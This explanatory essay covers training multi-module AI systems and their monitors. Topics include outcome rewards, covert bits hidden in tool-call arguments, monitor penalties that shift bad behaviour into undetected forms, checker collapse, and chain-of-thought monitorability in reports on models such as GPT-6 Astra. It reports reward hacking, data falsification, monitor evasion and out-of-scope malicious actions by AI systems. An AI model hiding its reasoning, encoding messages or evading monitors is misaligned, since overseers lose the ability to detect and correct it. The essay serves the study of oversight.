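*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, which a conventional program then solves. If that fails, a small language model chooses one of 21 named modules, such as a syntax fixer, to repair the problem or the plan. The model outputs only the module's name, and the system runs that module regardless of what led to the choice.

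HALO's small model learned from about 12,000 to 15,000 decisions, all from runs in which an external validator had accepted the final plan. It solved at least as many problems as a version that used GPT-5-mini to choose the modules, and it cost 0.4 cents per task instead of 18.

The researchers overstate their case when they call the decisions in an accepted run demonstrably correct. The validator checks only the final plan, so a pointless repair in a successful run can also count as a good decision, as the flawed Sydney plan could when the tool caller made up for it. A language model filtered the runs further and may have removed some of these cases. The validator also checks the plan against the formal problem, not the user's request. If a repair module deletes a condition the user cared about, a valid plan may become easier to find. The formal problem would then no longer match the user's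 request, even though every name in the system kept its meaning.

The arguments of a tool call are even less constrained. A search query is free text, so it can be valid and still hard to understand, like the *Jeopardy!* rewriter's query "gandhi gandhi".

Arguments can also carry information that the tool doesn't use. If `search("Canberra population")` and `search("population of Canberra")` return the same pages, and the writer can see which one the planner used, the choice can carry one bit. A limit on the number of results could carry four more bits if any of 16 values gives the same outcome. Program code can carry far more, because comments and variable names don't affect what the program calculates. Nothing suggests that training normally produces such codes, but an outcome reward wouldn't discourage them.

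Some tools are general-purpose models. One of AgentFlow's five tools is another copy of the language model, which answers when the planner chooses no outside tool. The planner may pass it the whole question, in which case the log correctly records the call but shows almost nothing about how the system found the answer. BLIP-2 had a similar role in the visual programs.

Designers can close some of these gaps by standardising calls before any other module sees them, which can include removing comments, renaming variables and setting a fixed number of results. They can also give the writer only what the tool returned and keep the call in a log for engineers. Search queries are harder to standardise because rewording them may change which pages are found.

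## Monitors inside the trained system

A monitor is a module that reads other modules' outputs or actions and judges them. Its verdict is also an intermediate output, intended to mean something like "this run contains no serious fault", and people act on it when they release a result or stop an agent. Fixed code protects the meaning of a tool call, but a monitor's verdict often lacks that protection. Whether the verdict keeps its intended meaning depends on whether the monitor stays outside training, supplies part of the other modules' reward, or is itself trained on the team's outcome.

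### A monitor outside the reward

Developers can test a monitor on cases whose faults they already know. Let $b$ be the share of cases that are bad, $t$ the share of bad cases the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of good cases it flags by mistake. The share of passed cases that are bad is then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{b(1-t)}{b(1-t) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 10% of cases are bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones. Then 1.2% of the cases it passes are bad.

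If the monitor's verdict has no effect on the reward, training does not favor changes to the other modules that alter what the monitor sees. The rates $t$ and $f$ can still shift, because training on the final result may change the modules' wording for other reasons, and a monitor tested on plain English may do worse on the new wording. The developers therefore need to repeat the test after training.

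A monitor can also influence training without entering the reward. If engineers train four versions of a system and release the one with the fewest flags, the monitor has affected which version was released. One choice among four conveys at most two bits of information, far less than a score on every training run, but the total grows with repeated choices.

### When a flag costs reward

Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags a run. The average penalty is proportional to the share of runs flagged,

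$$P(\text{flag}) = bt + (1-b)f.$$

Training can lower this by making bad behaviour rarer, which reduces $b$. It can also lower it by shifting bad behaviour towards forms that the monitor misses, which reduces $t$. An invented example with 10,000 cases shows how different the results can be for the same penalty:

| | Before training | After, if only behaviour changes | After, if the monitor also misses more |
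|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 1,000 | 206 | 500 |
| Bad cases caught | 900 | 185 | 200 |
| Bad cases passed | 100 | 21 | 300 |
| False alarms | 450 | 490 | 475 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 675 | 675 |
| Share of passed cases that are bad | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% |

In the last column, training has halved the bad cases, but the monitor now catches only 40% of those that remain. If the system releases every case that passes, it releases three times as many bad results as before.

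An engineer can't detect the problem from the number of flags. If they assumed that the monitor's error rates hadn't changed, they would calculate from 675 flags that about 206 cases were bad, when the actual number is 500. With 500 bad cases, the monitor would need to catch about 79% of them for a pass to be as trustworthy as it was at the start.

A real system ends up closer to whichever column describes the behaviour that is easier to learn. If the monitor detects nearly every form of the bad behaviour, stopping the behaviour is the easier way to avoid the penalty. If some forms go undetected and get almost as much reward, training can shift the system toward those forms instead.

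### Why designers might use the signal anyway

Leaving the monitor out of the reward has its own drawback, because an outcome reward can reinforce cheating, known as reward hacking. For example, a coding agent that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the full reward. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, March 2025) reported that a language model reading an agent's written reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the agent, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. Adding the monitor's judgment to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents, as long as the optimisation was light. Capability probably rose because the agents had to learn the task once cheating was no longer rewarded.

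The argument against is that heavier pressure can teach a model to keep misbehaving without revealing it in its reasoning. The developers then lose the evidence that made the monitor useful, and they may not notice.

If nobody relies on the monitor after training, the last column of the table is an improvement, with 500 bad cases instead of 1,000. But if the monitor is also the final safeguard, the same training has made the system more dangerous. Designers can use one monitor in the reward and keep another for checking. A growing gap between their results is then a warning, although two monitors built from the same language model may miss the same things.

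People can also inspect a random sample of the cases that passed. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 bad cases before training and about 32 afterwards, a large enough difference to notice.

### Training the checker with everyone else

A monitor can also learn from the shared outcome reward that trains planners and tool callers. Suppose the team scores 1 for releasing a good result, $-c$ for releasing a bad one, and 0 if the monitor blocks the result. If a case has probability $q$ of being bad, releasing it earns $(1-q) - cq$ on average, so blocking pays only when

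$$q > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty for bad results, the monitor never gains by blocking. Early in training, it may be unable to tell cases apart, so every case looks 10% likely to be bad. The best policy is then to pass everything if $c = 4$, where the threshold for blocking is 20%, and to block everything if $c = 20$, where it is about 5%. Once the monitor treats every case the same way, it can get stuck, because all its attempts at a case get the same score and so their advantages are zero.

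In *UnifiedPlayers*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) train a task setter, a solver and a checker in one system, each with its own reward. All three start as copies of one language model with 4 or 7 billion weights. The task setter writes a maths problem, the solver attempts it eight times using Python, and the checker writes four short programs that each accept or reject a solution. The solver's reward is the share of working programs that accept its solution, so it is calculated without an answer key.

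Liao and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. The task setter may drift towards easy or uncheckable problems, the solver may grow more confident in mistakes that the checker accepts, and the checker may accept everything, reject everything or keep writing the same program. These failures can reinforce one another and raise the system's internal rewards without improving its reasoning.

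To prevent this, the system makes five altered copies of each solution, using fixed rules. It changes a number in the code, deletes a step, swaps two steps, cuts the solution short and attaches a wrong answer, or mislabels the programming language. A checking program's reward is then

$$0.4\,a + 0.5\,r - 0.1\,s,$$

where $a$ is the share of original solutions it accepts, $r$ is the share of altered ones it rejects, and $s$ is how closely its code resembles that of the other programs. Before the deduction for similarity, the possible scores are:

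| Checker | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.40 |
| Decides by coin flip | 0.45 |
| Rejects everything | 0.50 |
| Accepts all originals and rejects all altered copies | 0.90 |

A constant verdict still earns about half of the maximum reward, but telling the two groups apart can earn much more. The system also trains one module at a time and freezes the other two, so the source of each module's rewards doesn't change while that module learns.

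Checkers trained with the cross-checks rejected 79% of altered solutions, compared with 21% for checkers trained without them. The solver's average score on seven maths benchmarks was 56.4 with the altered copies and 51.6 without. When the researchers froze the checker and trained the other two modules, the average was 52.9. The benchmarks have known answers, so these gains don't depend on the checker's verdicts. The gains also rule out a checker that rejected everything, since the solver would have had nothing to learn from it.

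### Unaltered and correct are different things

The checker's reward counts every original as right and every altered copy as wrong. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that an original may contain an error and an altered copy may still be correct. Errors in originals were probably common, since the solver's measured accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 63.3% over three rounds of training.

Suppose 40% of the originals are wrong. A checker that judged correctness perfectly would accept only the other 60%, so its reward would be at most $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.74$. A checker that accepted every original, including the wrong ones, and rejected every altered copy would earn 0.90. The reward therefore favours detecting alterations over detecting errors.

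The choice of alterations adds to this. Deleting a step, swapping two steps or mislabelling the language usually leaves the final answer unchanged. A checker that looked only at the answer would therefore reject about two of the five altered copies of a correct solution. The trained checkers rejected many more, so they had probably learned other signs of alteration. Some of those signs are useful, because a missing step can be a real fault.

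One illustrative check in the paper compares the final answer with the last number the solver's program printed. This catches cases where the solver reports a wrong answer that differs from the program's output. But if the program wrongly finds that 196 has 8 divisors and the solver reports 8, the solution passes because it is consistent with itself, even though the correct number is 9.

A checker trained alongside a solver can still get better at recognising errors if its score comes from facts that neither module can influence, such as an answer key or hidden tests. The solver then supplies new and subtler mistakes for the checker to learn from. The scoring should also give no credit for a constant verdict. One way is to multiply the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases passed, so that a checker that accepts or rejects everything gets 0. The monitor in the earlier example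 scores $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.86$ before training and $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$ after it.

*UnifiedPlayers* falls between these cases. The system has an exact record of which copies it altered, but not of which originals are right. Including some problems with known answers would help, as would periodically testing the checker on a fixed set of solutions that people have marked.

### Reasoning as the text a monitor reads

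Monitors of language-model agents often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The model uses this text to continue its work, while the monitor treats it as an account of why the model acts as it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Under this definition, reasoning that is hard for a person to read can still score well if the monitor can correctly predict those properties from it.

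The study found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much on average, but on some tasks that a model could manage with less reasoning, its reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

The study also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

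In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request. This gave the company a further reason for confidence in monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning when asked is less likely to do so to mislead a monitor.

### GPT-6 Astra

The picture had changed by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor under ordinary conditions, without any attempt to make the model avoid them:

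| What the monitor reads | Monitorability of Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often too short to contain the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it was empty. The content of its reasoning also contributed. In one set of health questions, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that change. The justification could be medically sound without being what produced the answer, just as a driving system can display a pedestrian correctly without using the display to plan. On the same questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the real influence more often than Sol's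 did, which is one reason the monitors that saw only actions and outputs improved.

Astra was also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

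OpenAI's policy is to keep written reasoning away from the automated graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning, and it is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of reasoning for Astra. Even so, the model's control over its reasoning grew during that training, along with its ability to complete tasks without any written reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause. One plausible explanation is that an outcome reward doesn't encourage a model to keep writing down steps it no longer needs. Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes the incentive to mislead it, but doesn't ensure that the model keeps writing the reasoning the monitor depends on.

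This makes one of the encouraging results harder to interpret. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them for Astra and 73 for Sol. As in the invented example, fewer flags can mean better behaviour or a weaker monitor. Leaving false alarms aside, if Astra behaved no better than Sol, the monitor's catch rate for Astra must have been less than half its rate for Sol.

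Evidence that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning is useful here. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, counted how often the models falsified data labels in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 0.17% of baseline runs and Sol in 36%. This supports the claim that behaviour improved. However, Apollo warned that Astra often recognised it was being tested, so low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about how it acts elsewhere. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra still took malicious actions outside its assigned scope.

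### Rewarding a readable account

OpenAI describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and says auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Monitors that see only actions are also limited, because when a model does badly at a task, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose. OpenAI is therefore looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity, and into training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding concealment.

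Such training would need to reward the model when the monitor correctly predicts its behaviour, even if that behaviour is misbehaviour, and penalise the misbehaviour separately, using evidence from the actions. This again requires independent facts about what the model did. Penalising the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning would instead reward reasoning that looks innocent. If the monitor were trained at the same time, it and the model could also develop a code that other monitors can't read, so the designers would have to freeze the monitor or test the reasoning on monitors that took no part in training.

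Even a policy of leaving the reasoning alone is hard to carry out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic mistakenly let written reasoning affect training more than once. Redwood added that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring that reasoning, so the company probably took more care with safeguards it considered central. It also praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

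The accidental grading may have done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found little sign of harm to monitorability. That fits the earlier finding that light pressure can be harmless, but it isn't evidence that sustained pressure would be harmless.

A change in how models compute could matter more for monitoring than any choice of reward. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune mainly worried about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique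 until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without one, a model's reasoning could become as hard to monitor as latent messages are for engineers to read.
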